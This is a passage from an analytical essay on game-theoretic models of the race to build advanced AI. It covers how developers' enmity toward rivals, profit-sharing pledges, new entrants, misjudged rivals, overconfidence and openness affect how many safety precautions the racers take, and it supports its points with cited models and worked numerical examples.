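A developer may be good at safety but have bad plans for the technology, or the reverse. In the calculations so far, the winner's AI either worked or caused a disaster, and what the winner did with a working AI made no difference. But a developer that trusts its own plans more than its rivals' has a reason to join the race, because it might win. Joining also changes how many precautions everyone else takes.

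### Money, security and goals

A rival's victory can cost a racer money, threaten its security, or put the AI to uses that it objects to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a firm that delays a release for extra testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. It adds that governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and that they may face a similar trade-off between safety and progress, especially if they think other countries aren't taking comparable measures. Even a developer that would lose no money and face no threat from the winner might object to whose instructions the AI would follow.

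The basic model combines financial losses, security fears and objections to a rival's goals into one number, *e*, which is the same for every pair of racers. That works fairly well for money, because losing a market costs about the same whoever takes it. Security depends on the pair, since a state has more to fear from an enemy's victory than from an ally's. Objections to goals can be one-sided. A company that wants to sell AI to everybody may not care that a rival wants to keep it from most people, while the rival finds the company's plans appalling.

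The three losses also matter differently to outsiders. If one company takes a market from another, its shareholders gain roughly what the other company's shareholders lose. The rest of the world has much more at stake in what the winner does with the AI.

### Who minds whose victory

The obvious fix is to give each racer a separate level of enmity toward each rival, which Armstrong and colleagues mention but don't pursue. The example below and the later ones about entrants and winners' goals are new calculations from their payoffs.

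Suppose A and B are labs in allied countries and C is a lab in a rival country. All three value a disaster at 0, so enmity and adjusted enmity are the same. If A or B wins, the other of the two loses 0.1 in profits. If C wins, A and B each lose 0.1 in profits, 0.3 in security, and 0.5 because they object to C's plans. C doesn't object to the others' plans, but if either of them wins, C loses 0.1 in profits and 0.4 in security.

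| Racer that loses | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **B** | 0.1 | – | 0.9 |
| **C** | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

If everyone knows everyone's capability and the best performer always wins, each follower accepts defeat as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than its gap divided by its enmity toward that leader. The leader has to satisfy both followers, so it chooses the lower of the two limits. With capabilities of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.1, the results depend on who is where:

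| Order of capability | Limit set by the second racer | Limit set by the third racer | Winner's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The six enmities average 0.5. A model that used this average for every pair would put the winner's safety level at 0.2 in all three races, which is right only when C is second. When B is second, B puts no pressure on the leader, and the danger comes from the racer in third place. In the earlier case with equal enmities, a known third-placed racer made no difference.

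Differences in values also change the case for mergers, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend because they reduce the number of teams. A and B are the most likely to merge, but they were never putting pressure on each other. If C leads and a merger raises the capability of A and B to 1.35, C's lead halves and its safety level drops from 0.11 to about 0.06. A merger between C and one of the others would remove far more enmity, but those teams are the least likely to agree to merge.

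### What sharing the profits can change

The Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge to donate a large share of any enormous profits, reduces the monetary part of enmity. Bova and colleagues apply the reduction to all of enmity (*e*) because they assume that the prize is divisible and its parts are interchangeable. They note that the prize could also be market share or economic power.

In the three-racer example, suppose the winner gives all its profits to causes that every racer values as highly as its own income. This lowers each enmity in the table by 0.1. The winner's safety level rises from 0.6 to 0.75 in the order A, B, C, from 0.2 to 0.25 in the order A, C, B, and from 0.11 to about 0.13 when C leads. If the enmities came entirely from lost profits, the same pledge would make all three races perfectly safe. But A and B also object to C's plans, and C could give away all its profits without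 changing them.

Losers may also dislike the causes that receive the money. Bova and colleagues call this dislike donation enmity, and it is *w* in the earlier formula. They point out that it depends on the rules for choosing causes, so limiting donations to highly effective causes would give a different value from giving every competitor an equal say. An equal say might therefore slightly reduce a dispute over goals, at least over how to spend the winnings, but it would not affect how the winner used the AI itself.

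Bova and colleagues find that purely commercial rivals become more willing to sign the clause as the number of competitors grows, which is also when it is most needed. With μ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, their formula implies that five firms would pledge the whole prize if donation enmity is below 0.67, while two firms would do so only below about 0.4. The five would therefore sign even if they liked the donations less than a rival's victory. Without a pledge, each of the five can expect a payoff of only 0.33, compared with 0.58 for each of two.

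Firms that already know who is ahead don't need to pledge the whole prize. In the earlier windfall example, the leader with a gap of 0.2 can achieve full safety by pledging 71% of it, which also raises the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 0.71.

Bova and colleagues suggest a pledge that takes effect only if every competitor joins, so that firms don't hold out while others sign. Getting every competitor to join would be difficult if one was a state-backed lab racing for security. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. A rival that distrusts the winner's goals has particular reason to worry about this.

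### Why another ordinary firm adds risk

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm splits its limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises the firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. Dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts more of it toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

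They also find a critical market size below which firms can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI. Above it, firms expect to lose but race anyway. In UChicago Harris's summary, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

A simplified example shows how the number of firms can produce this result. Suppose the winner's safety level is always 0.8, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth −1 and losing to a safe rival is worth 0. Each of *n* equal firms then expects 0.8/n − 0.2, which is 0.2 for two firms, zero for four and −0.04 for five. If one of the five dropped out, it would still face the 20% risk of disaster and expect −0.2. No firm gains by leaving, although all five would prefer that nobody built AGI. The firms in the paper choose their own safety levels, so the critical number of firms depends on more than this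 arithmetic.

More resources per firm always speed up the expected arrival of AGI, but their effect on safety also depends on the critical size. They make catastrophe more likely in a market above that size and less likely in one below it, where firms use them to increase safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain, which is almost the opposite of helping a well-meaning newcomer enter.

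Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the number of labs in a different experiment, where each added lab brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. The labs race through a takeoff period, which runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan measures a lab's reluctance to slow down as the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard for which it would accept one more month of delay.

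| Number of labs | Hazard reduction needed per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding a fifth lab has no effect, because labs always keep 5% of their computing power for safety and the first four already put the other 95% into research. The 75% risk for three labs is again an assumption. Here, adding labs doesn't change the total hazard at a given pace, so the risk rises only because labs race harder.

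If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, Gan's formula gives required reductions of 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Five labs are then no more reluctant to slow down than two, but any of the five could cause a catastrophe.

The labs in Gan's model compete only for money. A lab that survives the takeoff but loses the prize receives a quarter as much as the winner, which corresponds to an adjusted enmity of 0.75 toward every rival. Neither this result nor the one on fragmentation covers a newcomer with unusual goals.

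### The case for joining

A cautious developer that joins the race might win in place of a careless one, and it might also lead its rivals to take fewer risks. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

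A developer might also join because it fears a particular rival will win. If a dangerous rival is likely to succeed, staying out won't prevent the technology from existing. This was the reasoning behind the Manhattan Project, and it depended on the belief that Germany could build the bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail.

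### How a racer that never wins can do harm

*The Race to AGI*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, describes the companies racing to AGI as largely utopian, wanting AGI to bring about their ideal world. It criticizes them for increasingly cutting corners because they fear that the wrong people will build it. This is a campaign group's view of its opponents' motives, so it is weak evidence about them. But the basic model gives some support to ControlAI's underlying worry, even for an entrant that really is more careful than the others.

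Suppose two incumbents have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an adjusted enmity of 0.5 toward every rival. The leader's safety level is 0.6. A newcomer with an adjusted enmity of only 0.25 then joins:

| Newcomer's capability | Winner | Winner's safety level |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | Original leader | 0.6 |
| 1.3 | Original leader | 0.6 |
| 1.4 | Original leader | 0.4 |
| 1.6 | Newcomer | 0.2 |
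| 1.8 | Newcomer | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | Newcomer | 1 |

At a capability of 1.4, the newcomer never wins, but it raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 60% because the leader now has to discourage a follower 0.1 behind it instead of 0.3. The newcomer does no harm below 1.35 and makes the race safer only above 1.8. Between those values, including the whole range in which it has a narrow lead, it makes the race more dangerous.

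A newcomer at 1.4 would also do no harm if its adjusted enmity toward the leader were at most 0.17. But a developer that joins because it can't accept the leader winning has high enmity toward that leader almost by definition, which makes it a dangerous follower even if its goals are excellent. If its enmity is 1, it needs a caution (*d*) of at least 5 to compensate.

### An entrant that rivals could live with

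When luck plays some part, the newcomer sometimes wins, and its own safety begins to count. With several rivals, racer *i* chooses its safety level so that

m × (sum over rivals *j* of Pⱼ(sᵢ − (1 − rᵢⱼ)sⱼ)) = 1

where rᵢⱼ is its adjusted enmity toward rival *j*. This is the earlier two-racer condition with the rivals' terms added together. Take two equally capable incumbents who consider any rival's victory as bad as a disaster (*r* = 1), with m = 10. A third racer of the same capability then joins:

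| Newcomer | Incumbents' safety | Newcomer's safety | Newcomer's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins | 0.20 | – | – | 80% |
| Newcomer with r = 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 33% | 85% |
| Newcomer with r = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 23% | 83% |
| Newcomer with r = 0 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 14% | 81% |
| Newcomer with r = 0 that incumbents don't mind losing to | 0.27 | 0.38 | 14% | 72% |

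A more careful newcomer does less damage than an ordinary one. But even a newcomer with no preference about who wins raises the risk slightly if the incumbents dread its victory. Each incumbent now wins 43% of the time instead of 50%, so it takes fewer precautions because its recklessness is less likely to hurt it.

In the last row, the newcomer has the same values and the same chance of winning, and the only change is that the incumbents now regard its safe win as equal to their own. They still hate losing to each other, but they have less reason to take risks because they might lose to the safe newcomer instead. The newcomer reduces the risk as long as the incumbents' adjusted enmity toward it is below about 0.89.

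Incumbents who hate each other less gain less from a newcomer's good reputation, but they react less badly to its arrival. If their adjusted enmity toward every rival is 0.5, a newcomer with *r* = 0 leaves the risk at about 60%. If their adjusted enmity is 0.25, the risk falls from 20% to 19.7%.

Whether a developer with better goals makes the race safer therefore depends partly on what the incumbents think of those goals. A public project that would license its technology to the incumbents on fair terms could reassure them. A lab founded to keep the technology out of their hands would alarm them, even if the rest of the world thought it was right. Good intentions also don't help if the incumbents doubt them, because incumbents respond to what they expect the newcomer to do.

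### When better goals are worth a higher risk

So far, "safer" has meant a lower chance of disaster. Someone who cares what happens after a safe win might accept a higher risk to get a better winner. The earlier comparison of two racers, with m = 10 and a capability gap of 0.2, shows how much better the winner would have to be.

| Result | Racer with r = 0.5 leads | Racer with r = 1 leads |
|---|---|---|
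| Safe win by the racer with r = 0.5 | 19.6% | 8.1% |
| Safe win by the racer with r = 1 | 6.8% | 32.6% |
| Disaster | 73.5% | 59.4% |

If both kinds of safe win are equally good, it is better for the racer with *r* = 1 to lead. Now suppose that the racer with *r* = 0.5 has better goals. Count its safe win as 1, a disaster as 0 and the other racer's safe win as *v*. The two arrangements are equally good when

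0.196 + 0.068v = 0.081 + 0.326v, which gives v = 0.45

If a safe win by the more hostile racer is worth less than about 45% of a safe win by the milder racer, it is better for the milder racer to lead, even though this adds 14 percentage points of risk. Above 45%, it is better for the more hostile racer to lead because the risk is lower. If the more hostile racer has the better goals, it is better for that racer to lead because both its goals and the lower risk favor it.

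The threshold is similar in other decisive races, at 44% when m = 5 and 50% when the best performer always wins. It rises to 78% at m = 2, because both arrangements are then fairly safe and a modest difference in goals can outweigh the difference in risk.

This test is harder to pass than it sounds, because *v* measures how far the outcome is above a disaster. If an observer values the better safe win at 1 and a disaster at −9, then 45% of the way up from disaster is about −4.5. The hostile racer's victory would have to be roughly half as bad as the disaster before this observer preferred the riskier arrangement. Someone who fears human extinction would need to expect something far worse from the rival than an unfair distribution of profits or a government they dislike.

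The milder racer's own payoffs also fail the test. Its adjusted enmity of 0.5 means it values the other's safe win at half its own, which is above the 45% threshold. Its expected payoff is 0.244 if it starts behind and 0.230 if it starts ahead, so it is slightly better off letting the other racer lead, even though it would rather see that racer lose.

The same method shows whether a newcomer is worth its extra risk. In the three-racer calculation, a newcomer with an adjusted enmity of 0.5 raised the risk from 80% to 83%. Its entry is still an improvement if a safe win by an incumbent is worth less than about 65% as much as a safe win by the newcomer. For the newcomer with *r* = 0 whose victory the incumbents dread, that threshold is 83%, so its goals need to be only moderately better than theirs.

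In practice, the newcomer usually decides for itself whether its goals are better, and other developers can do the same. If every new entrant considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and all are equally capable, the risk rises from 80% with two racers to 88% with five. At most one of them can win, even if each joined to prevent a bad outcome.

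## What happens when racers misjudge each other?

In most of the calculations so far, racers knew how capable their rivals were and how badly they wanted to win. Real developers have to guess, and a developer can allow for its uncertainty about a rival unless it is sure of a wrong guess.

Take a leader with a known capability gap of 0.3, facing a follower whose adjusted enmity *r* is either 0.5 or 1. Suppose the leader must commit to a safety level first, and that it considers losing as bad as a disaster. A level of 0.3 beats either follower and is worth 0.3. A level of 0.6 is worth 0.6, but only the milder follower will let it win. The leader should therefore choose 0.6 if it thinks the follower is more likely than not to be the milder one. That choice may turn out badly, but it is still a sensible bet. A leader that is wrongly certain of the follower's hostility never makes the comparison.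 (This example and the other worked numbers here are new calculations, except where a source is named.)

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) distinguishes three gaps in what rivals know about each other. Mistrust is uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do. Misperception is an imperfect view of what the rival has done. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen, or how much it trusts you. A racer with all three gaps can still assess the odds correctly.

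### Misjudging a rival's capability

A leader that overrates its follower thinks its lead is smaller than it is. If the true gap is 0.3 and both racers have an *r* of 0.5, the leader should choose a safety level of 0.6. If it believes the gap is only 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 80%. The leader gains nothing by this, because it would have won anyway.

The same mistake by a follower is less harmful. A follower that thinks it is 0.5 behind expects the leader to be perfectly safe, so it accepts losing and chooses a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.3. The leader still wins, and if it knows about the mistake, it can raise its own safety level to 0.8.

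The dangerous mistake is for the leader to think it is behind. If it believes it trails by 0.3 when it actually leads by 0.3, it chooses the follower's safety level of 0.3, and the risk is 70%. The mistake has a smaller effect when luck plays a part in the race, but at a decisiveness of m = 10 it still raises the risk from 41% to 55%.

When capabilities are private, whether a team cuts safety because it overrates its rivals depends on how it overrates them. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 2, a team with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.8. If it thinks the range is 0.3 higher at both ends, from 0.3 to 2.3, it chooses 0.6. But if it thinks the range is 0 to 3, it still chooses 0.8, because the wider range lowers its estimates of both its chance of winning and the chance that a small cut in safety would decide the race, and these changes cancel out.

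Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate overrating a rival with the race for intercontinental missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up a race it seemed to be losing. The US Air Force privately thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The Americans sped up instead. By 1961, when they learned of their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000.

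Other sources support the main facts. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, an official American estimate in September 1961 lowered the estimated number of operational Soviet missiles from 140–200 to 10–25, which was still too high. A later intelligence estimate, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, states that the first Soviet model never had more than four launchers. The correction was gradual. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful spy satellite narrowed the uncertainty in August 1960, but that definitive proof came only in late 1961.

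The dates fit the explanation less well. If the United States had 40 missiles when it discovered its error and over 1,000 four years later, it built more than 95% of them after the discovery. The error may have started programmes that were then hard to stop, but it can't explain the whole build-up. By then the Soviet threat was also becoming real, as the later estimate was 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964. The case is good evidence that overrating a rival makes a state hurry, but weaker evidence that the state skips safety work to do so, because it is about numbers of weapons.

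### Misjudging a rival's values

Now suppose the leader knows the gap is 0.3 but has to guess the follower's *r*. Underestimating the follower's caution has the same effect as overestimating its enmity, because either mistake leads the leader to guess too high an *r*.

The leader chooses gap/*r* using its estimate of *r*. The result also depends on whether the follower foresees the leader's choice or wrongly expects the leader to have judged it correctly:

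| Follower's true r | Leader's estimate | Leader's safety | Winner | Risk if the follower foresees the choice | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Leader | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | Leader | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Leader | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Follower | 70% | 100% |

When the leader mistakes a mild follower for a hostile one, the risk rises from 40% to 70%, because the leader gives up half its safety to hold off a challenge the follower was not going to make.

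The opposite mistake makes the leader lose the race. A hostile follower that foresees a safety level of 0.6 can overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, so the winner is about as dangerous as it would have been without the mistake. The 100% figure arises because a follower with an *r* of 1 that expects to lose takes no precautions. If the leader is slower than expected, the follower wins by accident with a completely unsafe system.

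With some luck in the race (m = 10) and a leader whose own *r* is 0.5, unjustified suspicion raises the risk from 41% to 63% if the follower foresees the leader's choice. Unjustified trust in a hostile follower lowers it from 70% to 59%, because the leader still wins about a third of the time and is then much safer. If the hostile follower doesn't foresee the leader's choice, unjustified trust instead raises the risk to 79%.

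A leader has a selfish reason to err on the side of suspicion, because it can lose the race by trusting the wrong rival. Outsiders who care only about avoiding a disaster would often prefer it to be more trusting.

### How a peaceful rival comes to look hostile

Political scientists have studied this problem for decades as the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Jervis (1978) is a classic treatment. Weapons bought for defence can usually also be used to attack, so a frightened state looks much like an aggressive one. Its neighbours arm in response, which seems to confirm its fears.

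Acemoglu and Wolitzky give a simple version. Two states each choose to be peaceful or aggressive. Peace is worth 1 to each of them and mutual conflict 0. A state that attacks a peaceful rival gets *g*, which is less than 1, and the victim gets −*l*. Normal states would therefore rather have peace than attack, but a state may also be a bad type that always attacks. Peace is possible only if each state puts the chance that the other is bad at no more than

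(1 − g)/(1 − g + l)

If *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 2, the limit is 20%. To avoid an attack, each state has to think the chance that the other is bad is below that limit. If everybody knows that A is peaceful but A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is bad, A will attack. B expects this, so it attacks too, even if it is a normal state.

Jervis thought such spirals depended partly on leaders failing to understand them. Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, showed in 1997 how uncertainty about motives could drive rational states into conflict. In Kydd's model, each state either is greedy or wants only security. If greedy states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm.

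Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, find that even a tiny chance of facing a truly aggressive rival can set off an arms race when there are many types of government between the most aggressive and the most peaceful. Each government has a private cost of arming. Suppose this cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, arming alone brings a gain of 0.1, and being unarmed against an armed rival costs 12. Only the 1% of governments with a cost below 0.1 would arm whatever their rival did. But a 1% chance of facing one of them makes arming worthwhile for any government with a cost below about 0.22. Now 2.2% of governments arm, which makes arming worthwhile for those with a cost below 0.36, and so on. After 18 steps every government arms, although 99% of them would have preferred that nobody did.

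The chain reaction stops early if few governments are nearly willing to arm. It also requires doubt on both sides, so it can't start if everyone knows one government's preferences. For AI developers, this means a few reckless labs matter less than the number of other labs that are only slightly more patient.

### Which signals prove peaceful intentions?

A mild developer mistaken for hostile would want to correct the mistake, but a hostile developer would also claim to be mild. In the example with a gap of 0.3, a mild follower whom the leader takes for hostile has an expected payoff of 0.15. Convincing the leader that it is mild would raise this to 0.3. A hostile follower would gain more by passing for mild, because it could then overtake and get almost 0.3 instead of nothing. A sacrifice therefore proves that the follower is mild only if it would lower a mild follower's payoff by less than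 0.15 and a hostile one's by more than 0.3.

Kydd later studied when such a sacrifice exists. Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out the model with numbers in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Two states each choose whether to cooperate in each of two rounds, and the second round matters more. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting a cooperative rival, 0 from mutual refusal and −1 from being exploited. For a hostile state the first two values are swapped, so it would rather exploit a cooperative rival than cooperate with it.

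Suppose each state thinks there is a probability *t*, below one half, that the other is benign. Solving these payoffs shows that cooperating in the first round is credible proof of being benign if the first round's stakes, as a share of the second's, are between

2t and 2t/(1 − 2t)

When trust (*t*) is 20%, the first round must be worth between 40% and 67% as much as the second for only benign states to cooperate in it. If it is worth half as much, a benign state expects 0.2 from cooperating first and 0.1 from refusing, while a hostile state expects 0.1 from cooperating and 0.2 from refusing. Below this range, a hostile state also cooperates and waits for the more valuable second round, and above it, even a benign state is afraid to cooperate. A suitable range exists at any level of trust above zero, but at 10% trust it narrows to between 20% and 25%.

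Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory. As it predicts, benign players identified one another best at intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less often than predicted, especially when initial trust was low. Players still had considerable doubt about each other even after the most credible signals.

Talk alone can sometimes prevent an arms race. Baliga and Sjöström add an exchange of messages to their arms race model and find an equilibrium in which almost nobody arms, as long as aggressive governments are rare enough. The most peaceful and the most aggressive governments both send a friendly message, while those in between send a hostile one because they most want to know what the other side will do. Two friendly messages usually lead to peace, but an aggressive government can exploit this. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the 1935 naval agreement, which Hitler signed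 without intending to respect it.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI safety research and capability research both use chips and skilled staff, so a rival that can only count chips will struggle to tell them apart. A developer would show its intentions more convincingly by holding back a valuable but not decisive product, provided that rivals could see the product was ready.

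### Believing that one's own AI is the safe one

A racer can also misjudge itself. Tan's paper on shared catastrophic risk, first posted in December 2025, describes a "suicide region" and a "Saviour's Trap" as two dangers in a race to deploy artificial general intelligence.

In the basic race both players' systems are equally safe. Let *s* be the safety level, *V* the value of a working system, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* the harm that a disaster does to each player. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

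deploying first: sV − (1 − s)D − I

letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − s)D

The harm from a disaster, *D*, cancels out of this comparison, so deploying first is better whenever *sV* exceeds *I*. But the expected gain from deploying is positive only if *sV* exceeds *I* + (1 − *s*)*D*. In the suicide region, between these two limits, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A larger *D* widens the region.

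Suppose s = 0.5, V = 6, I = 1 and D = 10. Deploying first is worth −3 and letting the rival deploy is worth −5, so a player that is certain its rival is about to deploy should deploy first. But if neither deploys, both get 0, so a player whose rival is waiting should wait too. Mutual waiting is therefore also an equilibrium, just as mutual caution could be in the simple game at the start.

Tan's conclusion depends on treating the rival's acceleration as given, as Tan acknowledges when comparing the paper's model with one of the stage before a race begins. If the rival might wait, the size of the disaster matters again. Suppose that when both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first. If *D* is 10, a player does better by deploying only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to deploy. If *D* is 100, that threshold rises to 98%. A worse disaster therefore makes restraint easier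 to sustain, as long as each side believes the other may also hold back.

In the Saviour's Trap, each player thinks that its own system would be the safer one. The advantage of deploying first becomes

s(own)V − I + D(s(own) − s(rival))

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If each player puts its own safety at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.4, the premium is 2 and the advantage of going first rises from 2 to 4.6. A player now prefers to deploy if it thinks its rival is more than 38% likely to deploy, down from 75%.

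Tan is right that players find racing more attractive when they believe they are safer than their rivals. But the further claim that the players who fear disaster most will race hardest again requires a rival that is certain to deploy. With *D* at 100, a player that believes it is safer must be 77% sure that its rival will deploy before it deploys itself, so greater fear still discourages it from deploying.

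The belief can be correct. If one developer's system has a safety level of 0.6 and the other's has 0.4, letting the safer one go first reduces the risk from 60% to 40%. But Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as all having justified speed by claiming that their own approach to safety is superior, and at most one of those companies can be the safest.

The effect also appears when racers can adjust their safety levels. If a racer thinks its precautions are *b* times as effective as they are, while judging its rival's correctly, it behaves exactly as if its adjusted enmity were

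1 − (1 − r)/b

as long as it doesn't think it has reached perfect safety. Overconfidence therefore works like hostility. Two equally capable racers with an *r* of 0.25 choose a safety level of 0.8 at m = 10, so the risk is 20%. If each overrates its own precautions by a quarter, both act as though their *r* were 0.4. Their true safety level falls to 0.5 and the risk rises to 50%, although each believes that its own system has a safety level of 0.625. Greater fear of a disaster would help, but only up to a point. Both racers would stop at a true level of 0.8, because they would think it was perfect.

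### Which mistakes correct themselves?

Kydd's work suggests that tragic conflicts between peaceful states should become rare as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this may not happen when the states meet repeatedly. In their model, one state acts and the other responds to what it thinks it saw, sometimes mistaking a peaceful act for an aggressive one. The states swap roles in the next round.

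Suppose each state starts with a 5% suspicion that the other is a bad type, 5% of peaceful acts look aggressive, and *g* and *l* are again 0.5 and 2. The state that moves first will now risk a peaceful act if its suspicion is below about 30%. In the first round A acts peacefully, but B sees aggression. B's suspicion jumps to 51%, so B is aggressive in the second round. A allows for the possibility that B misread its first move, but its own suspicion still rises to 35%, which is enough to make it aggressive in the third round. B sees this as further aggression, and the two peaceful states fight forever.

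If A could see that B had misread it, A would understand why B was hostile and keep acting peacefully until B saw it correctly, which would end the conflict. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that peaceful states always reach lasting peace when misperceptions are public. If states remember only the latest move, they fall into cycles. They know that a conflict could have started by accident at any time, so they eventually learn little about the other side from being in one, and they try peace again. With these numbers, they would try peace every third round.

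More accurate observation makes such accidents less frequent but more damaging. If only 1% of peaceful acts looked aggressive, a single aggressive-looking act would raise B's suspicion to 84%. The states in this model care only about the current round, but more patient states might accept a temporary loss to find out what their rival is like, as they do in Kydd's model.

AI developers can probably correct errors about a rival's capability more easily than other errors, because the rival's products and chips provide evidence of it. But the missile race suggests that they may not correct these errors until after both sides have started building in earnest.

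Unjustified trust also tends to come to light, since a hostile follower overtakes the leader that trusted it. In a single decisive race, the leader learns this too late to use it. Unjustified suspicion is harder to discover. In the example with a gap of 0.3, a leader that chooses a safety level of 0.3 wins against either kind of follower, so if it sees only who won, it can't tell whether it could have been safer and will stay suspicious. It could learn the truth by inspecting the follower's precautions, because a follower with an *r* of 1 would have none and one with an *r* of 0.5 would have a safety level of 0.15.

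A developer's overconfidence in its own safety may last longer than its other misjudgments. A system with a true safety level of 0.5 still works half the time, and a developer that expected 0.625 sees each success as confirmation. Smaller accidents could correct the error before a disaster does. Tan doubts that such accidents would slow a race, because they make a disaster look worse without changing who gets the prize, and would-be saviours would speed up. That is most plausible when the accident happens to a rival, because it seems to confirm the saviour's belief that it is the safer developer. An accident in the saviour's own laboratory is evidence against that belief, and so reduces the saviour premium.

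## Does openness make a race safer when racers differ?

Racers misjudge one another partly because developers hide so much of their work, so an obvious remedy is for developers to disclose more. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, warns against treating openness as a single choice. A developer can be open about its science and source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, and these don't all affect a race in the same way. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, also asks which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed.

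Four kinds of openness matter most for race models. When a developer reveals its capability, rivals learn how close the race is. Publishing capability research makes them more capable. Showing unreleased models lets them notice sooner when the developer speeds up, and revealing its goals and safety practice lets them judge how much they would lose if it won. Nearly all the published results on openness below come from models in which every racer has the same values. The conclusions about racers who differ are therefore inferred from the published payoffs, and the worked numbers are new calculations unless a source is named.

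### Revealing how capable a racer is

Bostrom was ambivalent about openness on capabilities. It would help governments and the public prepare, but it made the race more dangerous in the basic model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the best performer always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race and again compare racers who know only their own capability with racers who know both. Revealing capabilities calms racers who turn out to be far apart and alarms those who turn out to be close. The calming effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In their main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge up to a decisiveness of about m = 6 and riskier above it. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

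Luck matters more when capabilities are public because the leader then uses its whole lead to be safer. This leaves the two racers' performances almost equal, so even a little luck makes the result uncertain. A small cut in safety no longer guarantees a win, and both racers become more careful. When capabilities are private, performances are usually further apart, so a little luck changes few results and the racers adjust slowly.

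The example gives only limited reason to avoid openness. If the best performer always wins, the two-team formulas give a risk of 49.5% whether knowledge is private or public, so public knowledge is clearly worse only over a middle range of decisiveness. The paper's formal proposition establishes only that the ranking depends on *m*, and the more specific pattern comes from simulations.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with historical cases. In October 1957 Sputnik showed the United States that it had underestimated Soviet progress. President Eisenhower, who had put little weight on speed, then gave the American satellite programme priority, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons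 but knew they were far behind and chose not to race. These cases show how hard states compete when they know where they stand, but provide little evidence about whether they skip precautions.

Racers who know they are behind may not always become more cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players who were behind made unsafe choices, which suggests as much. But those players could still catch up, so the result applies better to a narrow gap than to one that racers have no hope of closing.

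Now suppose the racers have different values. Everyone knows the leader's capability, but only the follower knows whether it is 0.1 or 0.5 behind. The leader considers both equally likely and, if it can't find out, has to choose one safety level for both cases. With m = 10, the results are:

| Leader's r | Follower's r | Leader's safety, gap hidden | Leader's safety, gap known to be 0.1 | Leader's safety, gap known to be 0.5 | Risk, gap hidden | Average risk, gap known |
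|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 63% | 66% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 55% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 49% | 44% |

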